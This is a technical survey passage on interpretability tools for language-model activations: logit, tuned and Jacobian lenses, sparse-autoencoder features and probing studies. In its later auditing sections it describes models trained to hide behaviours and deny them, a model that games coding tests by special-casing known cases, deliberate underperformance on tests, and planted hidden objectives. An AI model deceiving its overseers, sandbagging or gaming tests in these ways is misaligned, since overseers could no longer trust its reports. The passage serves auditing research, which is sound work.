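Fitting the map needs only the paired activations, but decoding its output also requires the unembedding matrix. At a width of 8,192, the covariance of h has no inverse until the user has at least 8,193 positions. A useful fit needs many more, from varied text, because neighbouring positions resemble each other. A million positions at two layers take up 33 GB, but the user can store just running totals for the means and the two covariance matrices. Each matrix takes 268 MB at four bytes per number.

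An unembedding matrix estimated from the model's outputs misses any dimensions that final-layer vectors never use. This does not affect readings made with a least-squares map, because the map's outputs always lie in the span of the final-layer vectors it was fitted to.

The drawback of regression is that it trains the map to predict an average vector. If a middle-layer activation is compatible with two very different final vectors, the map's output falls somewhere between them and may decode to a word that fits neither. The tuned lens's loss is instead lower when the lens splits the probability between the two likely words.

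### 482 lenses for one model

A full map for a model of width 8,192 has 8,192² + 8,192 parameters, or about 67 million. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) wanted lenses at six places in each of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B, including the inputs and outputs of the feed-forward steps, plus two more places, for a total of 482 lenses. Full maps for all of them would have 32 billion parameters, nearly half as many as the model.

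Their system, OmniLens, restricts each map to a small correction of the identity matrix:

A = I + c · P Q

where P is a d × r matrix, Q is an r × d matrix and c is a fixed constant. The rank r limits how many independent directions the correction can use. With b included, the map has 2dr + d parameters, which is about 1.06 million at rank 64. All 482 maps then have 509 million parameters and take up about 1 GB at two bytes each, compared with 65 GB for full maps.

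To choose the rank, the researchers trained lenses for 1,000 steps on GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and a width of 768. The table gives averages over the layers. The last column shows how often a lens's top token matched the full map's.

| Map | Parameters, relative to full | KL from the model's prediction | Same top token as full map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100% | 0.543 | 100% |
| Rank 8 | 2.1% | 0.799 | 57.0% |
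| Rank 32 | 8.3% | 0.696 | 65.5% |
| Rank 64 | 16.7% | 0.600 | 70.3% |
| Rank 128 | 33.3% | 0.574 | 74.6% |
| Rank 384 | 100% | 0.539 | 79.3% |

The researchers settled on rank 64 because higher ranks brought only modest gains. Cutting a trained full map down to that rank raised its final-layer divergence by 54%, while a map trained at rank 64 from the start came within 7% of the full one. GPT-2 is an easy test for low-rank maps, though, because rank 64 is a twelfth of its width but only 1/128 of the width of Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had no full maps at 70 billion parameters for comparison, but their tests on an 8-billion-parameter model also supported rank 64.

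In the last row of the table, the rank-384 lens predicted the model's output as well as the full lens did, yet the two lenses had different top tokens about a fifth of the time. A single surprising token may therefore come from how one lens was fitted, so it is worth checking with another lens.

Computing the loss also takes a lot of memory, because each lens scores the whole vocabulary at every position. Scoring only the model's 256 most likely tokens cut peak memory on GPT-2 from 16.3 GB to 4.7 GB, but it made the lenses at early layers less accurate. Scoring those 256 tokens exactly and estimating the rest from a reweighted random sample of 256 others used 8.2 GB. The average divergence was then 0.637, close to the 0.600 from scoring every token.

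Like the tuned lens, OmniLens trains only the map and leaves the readout fixed, so it needs no gradients from the language model. A user with read-only access could fit these lenses too, if the interface returned the values inside each layer as well as the residual stream.

### Visible in one place, changeable in another

Pettyjohn and colleagues had lenses at so many places that they could compare where a behaviour shows up with where changing the model alters that behaviour. At each place, they counted toxic words in the lens readings, then subtracted a toxicity direction from the activations and measured how much less toxic the model's text became.

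The intervention worked best outside the attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step. Earlier work had looked only at these heads, and on the 8-billion-parameter model, the five with the most toxic readings seemed like obvious targets because they held about 35% of the toxic signal across all heads. Changing the outputs of the feed-forward steps reduced toxicity the most, even though those outputs had the least toxic readings. Changing the inputs to those steps, which had highly toxic readings, made the text more toxic.

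Across the six kinds of place, the rank correlation between visibility and effectiveness was −0.43. With so few kinds, a correlation of that size could easily be chance, so it does not show that visible places are generally bad targets. The two opposite results for the feed-forward steps do show that a lens reading can point to the wrong place.

A lens did better in another experiment, where the researchers helped models answer questions that require two steps of factual recall. They added a vector for the missing intermediate fact and used the lens to choose which layer to add it to. On Llama 3.3 70B, the chosen layer gave 82% of the largest possible gain, compared with 66% for always using the last layer. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 61% and 34%. Lens readings can thus help choose where to intervene, but someone with only read access cannot check whether the choice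 is right.

### Words a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team published a lens that aims to show which concepts a model is ready to put into words, even if it is not about to say them. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) compute the map from the model's own derivatives instead of training it to match the output. Writing h(t, l) for the activation at position t after layer l, with L the last layer, the map is

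J = average of ∂h(t′, L) / ∂h(t, l)

The average is over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ at or after t. Each term is a Jacobian, a d × d matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which entry i of the final vector changes with entry j of the middle-layer activation. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses J in place of A and sets b to zero.

The standard Jacobian lens averages over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens, which is 1/512 of the text used for a tuned lens. Each prompt takes much more computation, because it requires one backward pass (a run through the network in reverse to obtain derivatives) for each of the d entries of the final vector. For a model with d = 8,192, the 1,000 prompts would need about 8.2 million backward passes, although researchers run them in batches. In Anthropic's tests, a lens fitted on as few as 10 prompts outperformed both the logit lens and the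 tuned lens at finding intermediate concepts.

The word game from the logit-lens example shows how the three lenses can differ. In that example, the vector (7, 1) decoded to the secret word "gold", but the logit lens decoded its rotated version (−1, 7) incorrectly. Suppose the later layers rotate (−1, 7) back to (7, 1) and then add (−6, 6), which changes the reply to "sorry". A well-trained tuned lens reproduces both steps, since both are needed to match the model's output. The Jacobian captures only the rotation, because the added vector doesn't depend on the activation and so has a derivative of zero.

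| Lens | Vector it decodes | Probability of "gold" | Probability of "sorry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | (−1, 7) | 0.01% | 99.7% |
| Tuned lens | (1, 7) | 0.04% | 99.4% |
| Jacobian lens | (7, 1) | 70.5% | 3.5% |

### Readings from Claude Sonnet 4.5

Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one test, they told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of "crookedly", the top lens token was "orange" at several layers. When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 during the same task, the lens gave "nine" at one depth and "seven" deeper in the model. None of these words appeared in the copied sentence. In other cases, the lens produced words for a bug in code the model was reading, and for an attempt to manipulate the model through text in search results.

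Readings from roughly the first third of the model were noisy and mostly uninterpretable. The lens may fail there, or early activations may contain no concepts that can yet be put into words. To help decide, the researchers blended the input vectors of two country names and followed the result through the layers without the lens. In early layers, the activation reflected the proportions of the blend. At about the depth where lens readings become clear, it began to settle sharply on one country or the other. This is evidence that something in the model changes at that depth, but it does not rule out readable concepts in earlier layers.

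The researchers could also change the activations. Before Sonnet 4.5 named a sport it had been asked to think of, they swapped the lens direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", and the model said "Rugby". Experiments like this support the view that the model uses what the lens finds. But a word's absence from the lens output is limited evidence that the concept is absent from the activation. The lens directions active at any one time explained at most 10% of the variation in activations, so most of an activation's content does not show up as words. The basic J-lens, like the logit lens, also has no entry for a concept that takes several tokens to write.

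### Do tuned lenses skip ahead?

Gurnee and colleagues say that tuned lenses tend to "skip ahead" to the model's output and miss the intermediate steps. On one question that required working out "Mars" and then its colour, the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the model, while the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red".

For a larger comparison, the researchers wrote six sets of prompts, each requiring an intermediate concept that was in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The J-lens found these concepts most reliably on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them. The tuned lens did worse than both. It found almost nothing on the poetry and word-association sets, where the researchers took readings at a line break or a full stop, positions where the next token reveals little about the content.

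This is largely to be expected, because training a lens to match the output doesn't reward it for showing an intermediate step that the output leaves out. When Gurnee and colleagues instead measured agreement with the model's next-token prediction, the tuned lens did best at every depth and the J-lens did worst, falling below even the logit lens through most of the model. The tuned lens is therefore a sensible way to find the depth at which a model's prediction settles, but it is poorly suited to finding the steps that led to that prediction.

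The tuned lens had a worse problem in the first third of the model, where its matrix A was close to the identity and nearly all its advantage over the logit lens came from b, which is the same for every input. It had learned which tokens are likely in general and was not using the activation.

A trained map with a different target does not have to skip ahead. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models sequences from artificial random processes with known next-token probabilities. They trained tuned lenses to match those probabilities instead of the model's output. In most combinations of model and process, the lens came closer to the true probabilities than the model's output did, so the activations held information that the output did not fully reflect. But a lens with an outside target is in effect a probe, and it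 can learn part of the task itself. Belrose and colleagues avoided this risk by using the model's own predictions as the target.

### Can reads replace the gradients?

If regression could recover the average Jacobian, J, a user with read access could fit a Jacobian lens without gradients. Yan and colleagues prove that it can when the activations have a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. In that case, J equals the least-squares slope from the activation to the expected final-layer vector, averaged over the present and later positions. Read access is enough to obtain every quantity in that regression.

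Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that hidden states are far from Gaussian, with heavy tails and a few enormous entries. This matters because regression and the Jacobian can then give different results. Suppose one entry of an activation is 1 when a prompt is about spiders and 0 otherwise, and a later layer writes "eight" whenever that entry is above one half. Regression finds a slope of 1, because "eight" always accompanies the spider entry. The derivative is zero at both 0 and 1, because a tiny change to the entry doesn't cross the threshold. The regression map would therefore show "eight" before the model has computed it, and the Jacobian would not. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* gives much the same explanation for why regression picks up the results of later computation.

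More data would not solve the problem. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) shows that two models can produce identical activations on ordinary text and still have different Jacobian lenses. For example, suppose a middle layer only ever produces the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), equally often. In one model the later layers turn (u, v) into (u, v), and in the other into (u + 4uv, v). Both models give the same final vectors, because uv is zero for both activations. But averaging the derivatives gives

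J = [1, 0; 0, 1] for the first model

J = [3, 2; 0, 1] for the second

with a semicolon between rows. Applied to (0, 1), the first map gives (0, 1) and the second gives (2, 1), which can decode to a different word. Derivatives depend on how a model would respond to activations that ordinary text never produces, and reading cannot reveal that.

A regression map may still be a usable approximation. Yan and colleagues found that its theoretical and measured errors on Qwen3-8B shrank towards the last layer. However, the plain logit lens already works well in late layers.

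### Applying someone else's Jacobian lens

Applying a precomputed J requires no gradients. The user multiplies an activation by J and decodes the result, so one vector from one layer and position is enough. At a width of 8,192, J takes 134 MB per layer at two bytes per number, and the user also has to store the unembedding matrix.

*Jacobian Lens*, from the interpretability tools site Neuronpedia, offers ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest being Llama 70B, under the permissive MIT licence. The lens has to match the model. *Silent Dissent* (2026), which looks for a language-model agent's original premise after the agent has given in to a majority, used the released lenses for Qwen and Llama. The Gemma lens had been fitted to the base model, so the researchers fitted a new one to the instruction-tuned version with 100 text sequences. A user with read-only access could not have done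 this and would have had to use the base model's lens and accept some uncertainty. Tuned lenses still worked after a similar transfer from LLaMA to Vicuna, but that does not establish that Jacobian lenses will.

A user who is interested in only a few words can reduce the lens to a set of linear probes. Leaving out the scaling by the root mean square, which does not affect the ranking, the score of word v is

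score(v) = [ Jᵀ (g ⊙ u_v) ] · h

with g and u_v as in the logit lens. The part in square brackets is a fixed direction of d numbers, so a list of 1,000 words takes 16 MB per layer at a width of 8,192. Unlike an ordinary probe, these directions need no labelled examples.

*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) uses such directions to measure a model's uncertainty. It sorts words for doubt and certainty into four kinds, such as ambiguity and conflicting evidence, and for each kind subtracts the average certainty direction from the average doubt direction. Projecting a token's activation onto the resulting directions shows which kind of uncertainty is present at that token. The overall score multiplies the alignment between these directions and the activation at the end of the model's reasoning by the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions, a measure of how spread out they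 are. Across three reasoning models and four benchmarks, the score outperformed established methods without needing answers marked right or wrong. Part of that success comes from the entropy, which is calculated from the model's output and not from the lens.

Ostrow and colleagues show theoretically that averaging favours directions with large effects that stay similar across positions and contexts, so the lens is likely to miss directions whose effects are small or inconsistent. For example, if a direction makes "yes" more likely in half of all contexts and equally less likely in the other half, its average effect is zero, even though the model may rely on it constantly.

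The J++-lens, described in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026), is a refinement meant to reduce this loss. It is built by sorting activations into eight clusters, averaging the Jacobians within each cluster, and combining the averages using weights learned from tasks with known intermediate answers. The finished lens is still a single matrix per layer, so applying it requires no extra access, but building it requires labelled tasks as well as gradients.

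### Replications and a failure on GPT-2

*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* reports that its author and two collaborators reproduced several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, with a lens fitted on 25 prompts. They also fitted a lens for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, using four prompts and about an hour on eight GPUs. This second lens seemed to do reasonably well, though they checked it less thoroughly. The review recommends using the lens to suggest hypotheses and warns that it will probably produce false positives.

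A reader who commented on the review tested whether Neuronpedia's lens for Qwen 2.5 7B could detect the model silently following hints. The lens scored 0.746 on held-out data, against 0.690 for a baseline that only weighted word counts. This lead was smaller than the reader had required in advance. The lens produced no spurious signal on control inputs without the behaviour.

In an independent test on GPT-2, the J-lens was less accurate than the logit lens at recovering the model's next token at all 11 layers tested on the small version and at 22 of 23 on the medium one. Fitting the J-lens on five times as much text did not help on the small version. This part of the result agrees with Anthropic's findings on Claude, where the J-lens was also the worst of the three lenses at next-token prediction.

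In the same test, the J-lens was worse at predicting the next five tokens, which is harder to dismiss because the method includes effects on later positions. But the lens is meant to find unspoken intermediate concepts, which are not the same as the words that follow, and the test did not measure whether it finds them. In a separate experiment on GPT-2 Medium, adding a multiple of the identity matrix to J improved the lens's agreement with the model's output and, at one middle layer, put it slightly ahead of the logit lens. These results suggest that a raw Jacobian can be badly scaled in small, old models, but they provide little evidence about whether it finds hidden steps in large ones.

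The J-lens's advantage over the logit lens also depends on the architecture. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gives an example in which a model describes a sport without naming it. At a middle layer, the J-lens assigned the sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens returned punctuation fragments. On the looped model Huginn, the logit lens already showed the right word weakly, and the J-lens made it stand out more.

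### What each lens requires

All of these lenses can decode a single activation, and all need the unembedding matrix to do it. They differ in what else they require beforehand. Sizes are for one layer of a model with a width of 8,192.

| Lens | Access for fitting | Text for fitting | Size of map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | None | None |
| Least-squares map | Reads at the chosen layer and the last | At least 8,193 positions, preferably many more | 134 MB |
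| Tuned lens | The same reads, plus the unembedding matrix | 65.5 million tokens in 2023 | 134 MB, or 2.1 MB at rank 64 |
| Jacobian lens | Gradients through the model | 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens; 10 to 25 can be enough | 134 MB |

A user looking for steps that a model doesn't write out should start with the model's Jacobian lens, if one has been published, apply it to the middle and later layers, and compare its words with those from the logit lens. If the model's owner has released neither weights nor a lens, the logit lens is better for finding those steps than a tuned or least-squares map, though either map can show how early the final answer becomes predictable.

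## Sparse-autoencoder features from a supplied dictionary: a test on 113 tasks

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes an activation with directions that a separate network has learned from millions or billions of other activations, whereas a lens can use only tokens from the model's vocabulary. The SAE's dictionary usually has several times as many directions as the activation has dimensions, but only a few dozen are used for any one activation. Ideally, each direction, or feature, stands for a single concept, such as basketball or apologising. Training a large dictionary takes so much data that a user with read-only access usually uses one that someone else has trained.

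### From an activation to a few active features

The SAE's encoder turns an activation h into a list f of feature strengths. The decoder then adds up the feature directions in those proportions to approximate the original activation:

f = JumpReLU(W_enc (h − b) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are learned matrices, and b, b_enc and b_dec are learned biases. In many SAEs, b is the same as b_dec. JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold θ and sets the feature to zero unless its score z exceeds the threshold:

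JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

Some SAEs use a different rule, TopK, which keeps the k highest scores for each activation.

Suppose a model has width 2 and its dictionary has four features, each with the same direction in the encoder and the decoder. Let b and b_dec both be (1, 1), and let b_enc be zero. For the activation (5, 1.5), subtracting the bias leaves (4, 0.5), and the features score as follows:

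| Feature | Direction | Score | Threshold | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 4.0 | 1 | 4.0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.8 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | −4.0 | 1 | 0 |

Only feature 1 is active. The decoder returns 4 × (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (5, 1), which is close to the original. Feature 3 scores fairly high, at 2.8, but 2.4 of that comes from the overlap between its direction and feature 1's. The thresholds prevent the SAE from counting this overlap twice. If it kept every positive score, three features would be active and the reconstruction would be (6.68, 3.74).

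An SAE can run on a single activation from one layer and position. Reading one JumpReLU feature requires only one row of the encoder, the biases and a threshold, so it takes no more computation than a linear probe. A TopK feature also depends on the scores of all the other features. For a model of width 8,192 and a dictionary of 65,536 features, the encoder and decoder each take up 1.07 GB at two bytes per number. Fifty active features, each stored as a four-byte index and a two-byte strength, take up 300 bytes, compared with 16,384 for the activation. But the features only approximately reconstruct the activation, so a user who may want to try other methods later should keep the activations too.

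Read access is also enough to train an SAE, because the usual training loss compares h with ĥ and needs no gradients from the language model. The obstacle is the amount of text required. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained fairly small dictionaries on 5 million activations each. At a width of 8,192, each set of activations would take up 82 GB. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, used a dictionary of about 512,000 features for GPT-4o, initially trained on 136 billion tokens. The activations for those tokens would fill 2.2 petabytes at the same width.

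### Checking that the dictionary fits

An SAE accepts any vector with the right number of entries, so a mismatch produces no error message. The user has to make sure that the activations come from the same model checkpoint, layer and site within the layer as the ones the SAE was trained on, and that they are scaled the same way.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a large collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models. The collection has separate SAEs for three sites in each layer: the outputs of the attention heads, the output of the feed-forward step, and the residual stream after that step. An SAE for the feed-forward output would still run on residual-stream vectors, but its features would be meaningless. Layer numbers are another common source of error because Gemma Scope 2 calls the first block layer 0, while some interfaces use 0 for the starting vectors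 and so number each block one higher.

SAEs also differ in how they scale their inputs. During training, McDougall and colleagues divided the activations by a constant and subtracted the decoder's bias before encoding. They then built both steps into the released weights, so the released SAEs take raw activations with nothing subtracted. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 centre and normalise each token's activation in a separate step before encoding it.

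Two numbers help reveal a mismatch. One is the average number of active features, known as L0. The other is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = mean ‖h − ĥ‖² / mean ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. In the example above, suppose h̄ is (1, 1). The squared error is 0.25 and the squared distance from the average is 16.25, so this activation has one active feature and 1.5% of its variance unexplained. Now suppose the server returns every activation at twice the expected scale. The activation becomes (10, 3) and the average (2, 2). Three features are active, and the unexplained share rises to 75%. At a tenth of the expected scale, no feature is active at all.

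A user can compute both numbers on ordinary text and compare them with the published ones. McDougall and colleagues used 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens and left out padding and the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. The comparison is less likely to reveal that the model is a fine-tuned version of the one the SAE was trained on, because an SAE can still reconstruct most of a fine-tuned model's activations well, even though it may lack features for whatever the fine-tuning added.

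### Very large activations

A low FVU can also be misleading when the SAE does match the model. Many language models produce massive activations, which are enormous values in a few entries of the vectors at a few positions. Delisle and Tan found that these can place up to 99.9% of all the variance along one direction. If w is that direction's share of the variance, then

FVU = w × FVU along it + (1 − w) × FVU elsewhere

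If the dominant direction accounts for 99% of the variance (w = 99%), an SAE that reconstructs it perfectly but misses a third of the remaining variance has a reported FVU of only 0.33%. On Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan trained SAEs that explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction, where most of the information about the text probably is.

Massive activations often occur at the first token, so many researchers exclude it. For Llama-3.1-8B, excluding it reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the share remained at 99.7% because large values also occurred at other positions. Users should therefore measure the share on their own activations, which requires only read access. Delisle and Tan estimated the direction from 50,000 activations.

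Overall FVU understates the error outside the dominant direction more for some released dictionaries than for others. For Gemma Scope 2, the median error outside that direction was 2.1 times the overall FVU. The ratio was close to 1 for the earlier Gemma Scope and for Llama Scope, but 98.8 for Qwen Scope. Qwen Scope's makers had removed extreme activations before training, and when Delisle and Tan removed about 0.8% of activations in the same way, the ratio fell to about 1.03. The dictionary was therefore fine on ordinary tokens, and its overall FVU was misleading because the test included activations that its makers had excluded.

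Massive activations also affect which features look important. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much removing each one harmed the model's predictions. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no close match in another SAE trained from a different random start. A read-only user can't compute this ranking but might rely on a published one. Excluding features that point even slightly along the dominant direction fixed most of the problem, and a read-only user can do this with just the decoder and some activations. Across whole dictionaries, only about half of the features recurred between training runs, even when the researchers removed the dominant direction before training. A feature's absence from a dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

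### Gemma Scope 2 and its labels

Gemma Scope 2 covers models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions. The team made the chat dictionaries by further training copies of the base ones on the chat models' own replies. At four depths in each model, users can choose residual-stream dictionaries of about 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 or a million features. Other layers have fewer options. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* download page for one of the chat models recommends 64,000 or 256,000 features with 30 to 60 active at a time, and each dictionary comes with a file that records its exact L0 (the average number of active features). The collection also includes dictionaries that combine four layers, which require four activations per position.

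A feature is at first an unlabeled number. To label it, researchers show a language model passages where the feature is active and passages where it is not, and ask what the first group has in common. McDougall and colleagues then test the description by having the language model use it to predict which new passages activate the feature. Features that are active less often tend to score slightly better on this test.

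Labels can still be wrong. One Gemma Scope feature identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A user who plans to rely on a feature should first run varied text through the model and look at the passages that activate the feature most. This takes many more activation reads than applying the feature does, but no additional access.

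### The 113 tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE features make better inputs for a probe than raw activations. They used 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether an athlete plays basketball, and whether a sentence is grammatical. For each prompt, they read the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the layer where ordinary probes did best. With up to 1,024 training prompts per task and 3,584 numbers per activation, one task's training activations take up at most about 7 MB.

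To build an SAE probe, they ran these activations through a Gemma Scope dictionary and compared each feature's average strength in the two classes. They kept the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most and fitted a logistic regression to them. The other probes used raw activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

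The researchers tested whether SAE probes would help someone who already had the five standard methods. For each task, they chose the method with the best validation AUC and recorded its test AUC, first choosing from the standard methods alone and then with SAE probes included. For mislabelled and shifted data, validation performance would have been a poor guide to test performance, so they compared logistic regression with a single SAE probe instead.

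| Condition | What the researchers varied | Average effect of SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing; up to 1,024 training prompts | Slightly worse |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training prompts | No gain |
| Imbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positives | No gain |
| Mislabelled data | Up to half of the training labels flipped | Worse than logistic regression |
| Shifted data | Eight tasks with translated, reworded or harder test prompts | Worse than logistic regression |

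In standard conditions, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but choosing it on those tasks slightly lowered the average test score. The researchers had used test scores to choose the SAE settings, which if anything favoured the SAE probes. A replication on Llama-3.1-8B did not cover shifted data but gave the same overall result in every other condition. The researchers also compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 on a smaller Gemma model. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

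An SAE computes its features from an activation, so they cannot contain more information about a prompt than the activation does. They could still help a probe learn from fewer examples by separating concepts in advance. The study found no such advantage when training data were scarce, which is where it should have appeared. This is strong evidence against routinely using SAE features to detect a concept that the user can already name and label.

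One of the shifted tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature did this with an AUC of 0.999 on English prompts but only 0.64 on French ones. The researchers then tried the phrase in 15 other languages. The feature was most active on the English version and did not respond to the French one at all. Its label mentioned living rooms and parlours but no language, so a user who trusted the label would have expected the feature to work in French too.

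### Features pooled over many positions

The 113-task study mainly used activations from the last token, but a monitor can instead take each feature's maximum over all token positions. This makes little sense for raw activations, because their individual entries usually have no clear meaning.

In a follow-up test, Kantamneni and colleagues tried SAE probes that pool features across tokens. Last-token SAE probes beat last-token baselines on 2.2% of the datasets, and pooled SAE probes beat the same baselines on 19.6%. But when the researchers added an attention-pooled probe on raw activations to the baselines, the pooled SAE probes won on only 8.7%. More than half of their apparent advantage came from comparing a method that read every position with one that read only the last. The numbers of wins are small. The percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, although the researchers describe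 a sample of 60.

Tillman and Mossing reached a more favourable conclusion in tests on GPT-4o. They trained probes to detect harassment, violence, incorrect answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. Probes on the 1,000 most useful max-pooled features generally outperformed probes on the last token's raw activation. The exception was film reviews when training data were limited, probably because most of the sentiment information was already at the last token. They did not test an attention-pooled probe on raw activations, so some of the advantage may again have come from pooling.

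With few labels, a simpler technique generally did better than SAE features. Tillman and Mossing added a question to the end of the passage, such as whether it contained violence, and trained an ordinary probe on the last token's activation. With plenty of labels, this did about as well as SAE features. It also did better when the test data differed from the training data. In that setting, SAE probes did worse than ordinary ones in two of four comparisons. A user with read-only access can apply this technique because it changes only the input text, though each passage needs a second run through the model.

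The best evidence that SAE features help in a working monitor comes from Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, needed to find personal information such as names and addresses in messages to its AI agents. For privacy reasons, Goodfire trained its probes only on synthetic messages. The probes classified each token separately, using activations from layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B and a dictionary of 32,768 features. Rakuten deployed the SAE probes, which lost much less accuracy than raw-activation probes when moved from synthetic to real messages and also beat attention probes.

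Here the features helped with a known concept when the data changed, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues found that they did worse under those conditions. Goodfire suggests several possible reasons, including its smaller dictionary, the larger difference between training and test data, and the many Japanese messages. SAE probes had no advantage on English-only synthetic data. A smaller language model fine-tuned by the team for the task matched the SAE probes at finding the exact boundaries of personal information, and did better when partial matches counted. The result is a good reason to include SAE probes in a comparison when the training data are synthetic, but it comes from one deployment and does not outweigh the results from eight tasks with shifted data.

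### Concepts that nobody has labelled

A dictionary offers thousands of candidate concepts, so the user does not have to choose one in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this explains much of the disagreement about SAEs. In their view, the negative results come from tasks where the researcher specifies the concept in advance, and SAEs are most useful when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for.

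Their main example is a study of what makes people click on news headlines. Researchers trained an SAE on vectors that represent the headlines, selected the features that best predicted engagement, and labeled them. Each label became a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protests get more clicks". This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly or using topic models, and human raters found them more helpful. Movva also led the headline study, so the argument relies partly on its authors' own work.

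Errors in the features matter less when the features are only used to suggest hypotheses, because a researcher with a hypothesis can label the texts for the concept directly and no longer needs the SAE. A feature that misses mentions of living rooms in French text would make a poor multilingual detector, but it could still suggest that living rooms are worth investigating. Some hypotheses about a model's internal workings are harder to check. Peng and colleagues cite a study in which features for "rabbit" were active before a model began the line of verse that ended with that word. The study confirmed that the model was planning ahead by changing its activations, which a read-only user could not do.

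Kantamneni and colleagues found that features can also reveal problems in a dataset, though ordinary probes could do this too. In a dataset of human and AI writing, one useful feature was active mostly on punctuation. This led them to notice that the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. A logistic regression probe, run over 2.8 million tokens of other text, also pointed to punctuation. The dictionary was more convenient because its features already had labels and example passages, and it could suggest several separate explanations at once.

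In another case, a feature was active on ungrammatical sentences that a well-known dataset had labelled as grammatical. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the dataset's sentences and disagreed with a quarter of their labels. A classifier that used only this feature had little capacity to fit labelling mistakes, and on the sentences with disputed labels it agreed with the vote considerably more often than logistic regression on the full activation did.

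SAE features suit audits for hidden behaviour because the auditor does not know what to look for. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to deny having it. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the investigator and made ten guesses about each model. To supply it with SAE features, the team read activations at layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B for every token of 50 general prompts, took the 50 strongest features at each position, and discarded positions where the features had no common theme.

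The features gave little benefit overall. The investigator identified 35.5% of the behaviours with only ordinary conversation and 58.0% with the best tool, which generated many varied text openings for the model to continue. Features clearly helped with one model, which had a hidden scepticism of AI regulation. They pointed the investigator towards AI governance, which raised its success from 1 run in 16 to 8. But two prompting tools succeeded in 15 runs on the same model.

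Sometimes the features included a useful clue that the investigator missed. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the known test cases. Its features included one for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that how a tool is set up for the investigator matters as much as the method behind it, though they add that this may become less true as investigators improve. The dictionary may also have limited the investigator, because its makers had trained it on the original Llama model, and it might have had no feature for some of the new behaviours.

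Training a new dictionary for each suspect model would avoid that mismatch, but it takes time. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team tasked with finding models that deliberately underperformed on tests skipped SAEs for this reason. A later analysis found features for programming errors, hedging and refusal among the strongest in two of the underperforming models. The researchers still disagreed on whether this would have helped the team.

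*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports a much clearer success with newly trained SAEs. Its researchers planted three hidden objectives in Mistral and Qwen models, including promoting a fictional dessert brand. They subtracted the part of each activation that a reference dictionary could reconstruct and trained a new SAE on the rest. They then ranked the new features by how much more strongly each one activated on prompts that brought out the objective than on control prompts. A feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs.

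This was an easier problem than most auditors face, because the researchers already knew which prompts would bring out the objective. The activations also came from full transcripts in which the model acted on the objective, so an auditor could have found the dessert brand by reading the replies. In a harder test, the auditor would not know which prompts trigger the objective and would see only activations from before it appears in the text.

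## Comparing two models on the same inputs: representational similarity and activation differences

The methods so far use activations from one model at a time. With activations from two models on the same texts, a researcher can also study whether the models represent those texts similarly, or what changed when one model was fine-tuned into the other. The same entry in an activation vector generally has different meanings in separately trained models, and the vectors often differ in width, so they can't be compared entry by entry. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which the neuroscientists Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced in 2008, avoids this problem by measuring the distances between inputs within each model and comparing those distances across models.

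### Correlating two tables of distances

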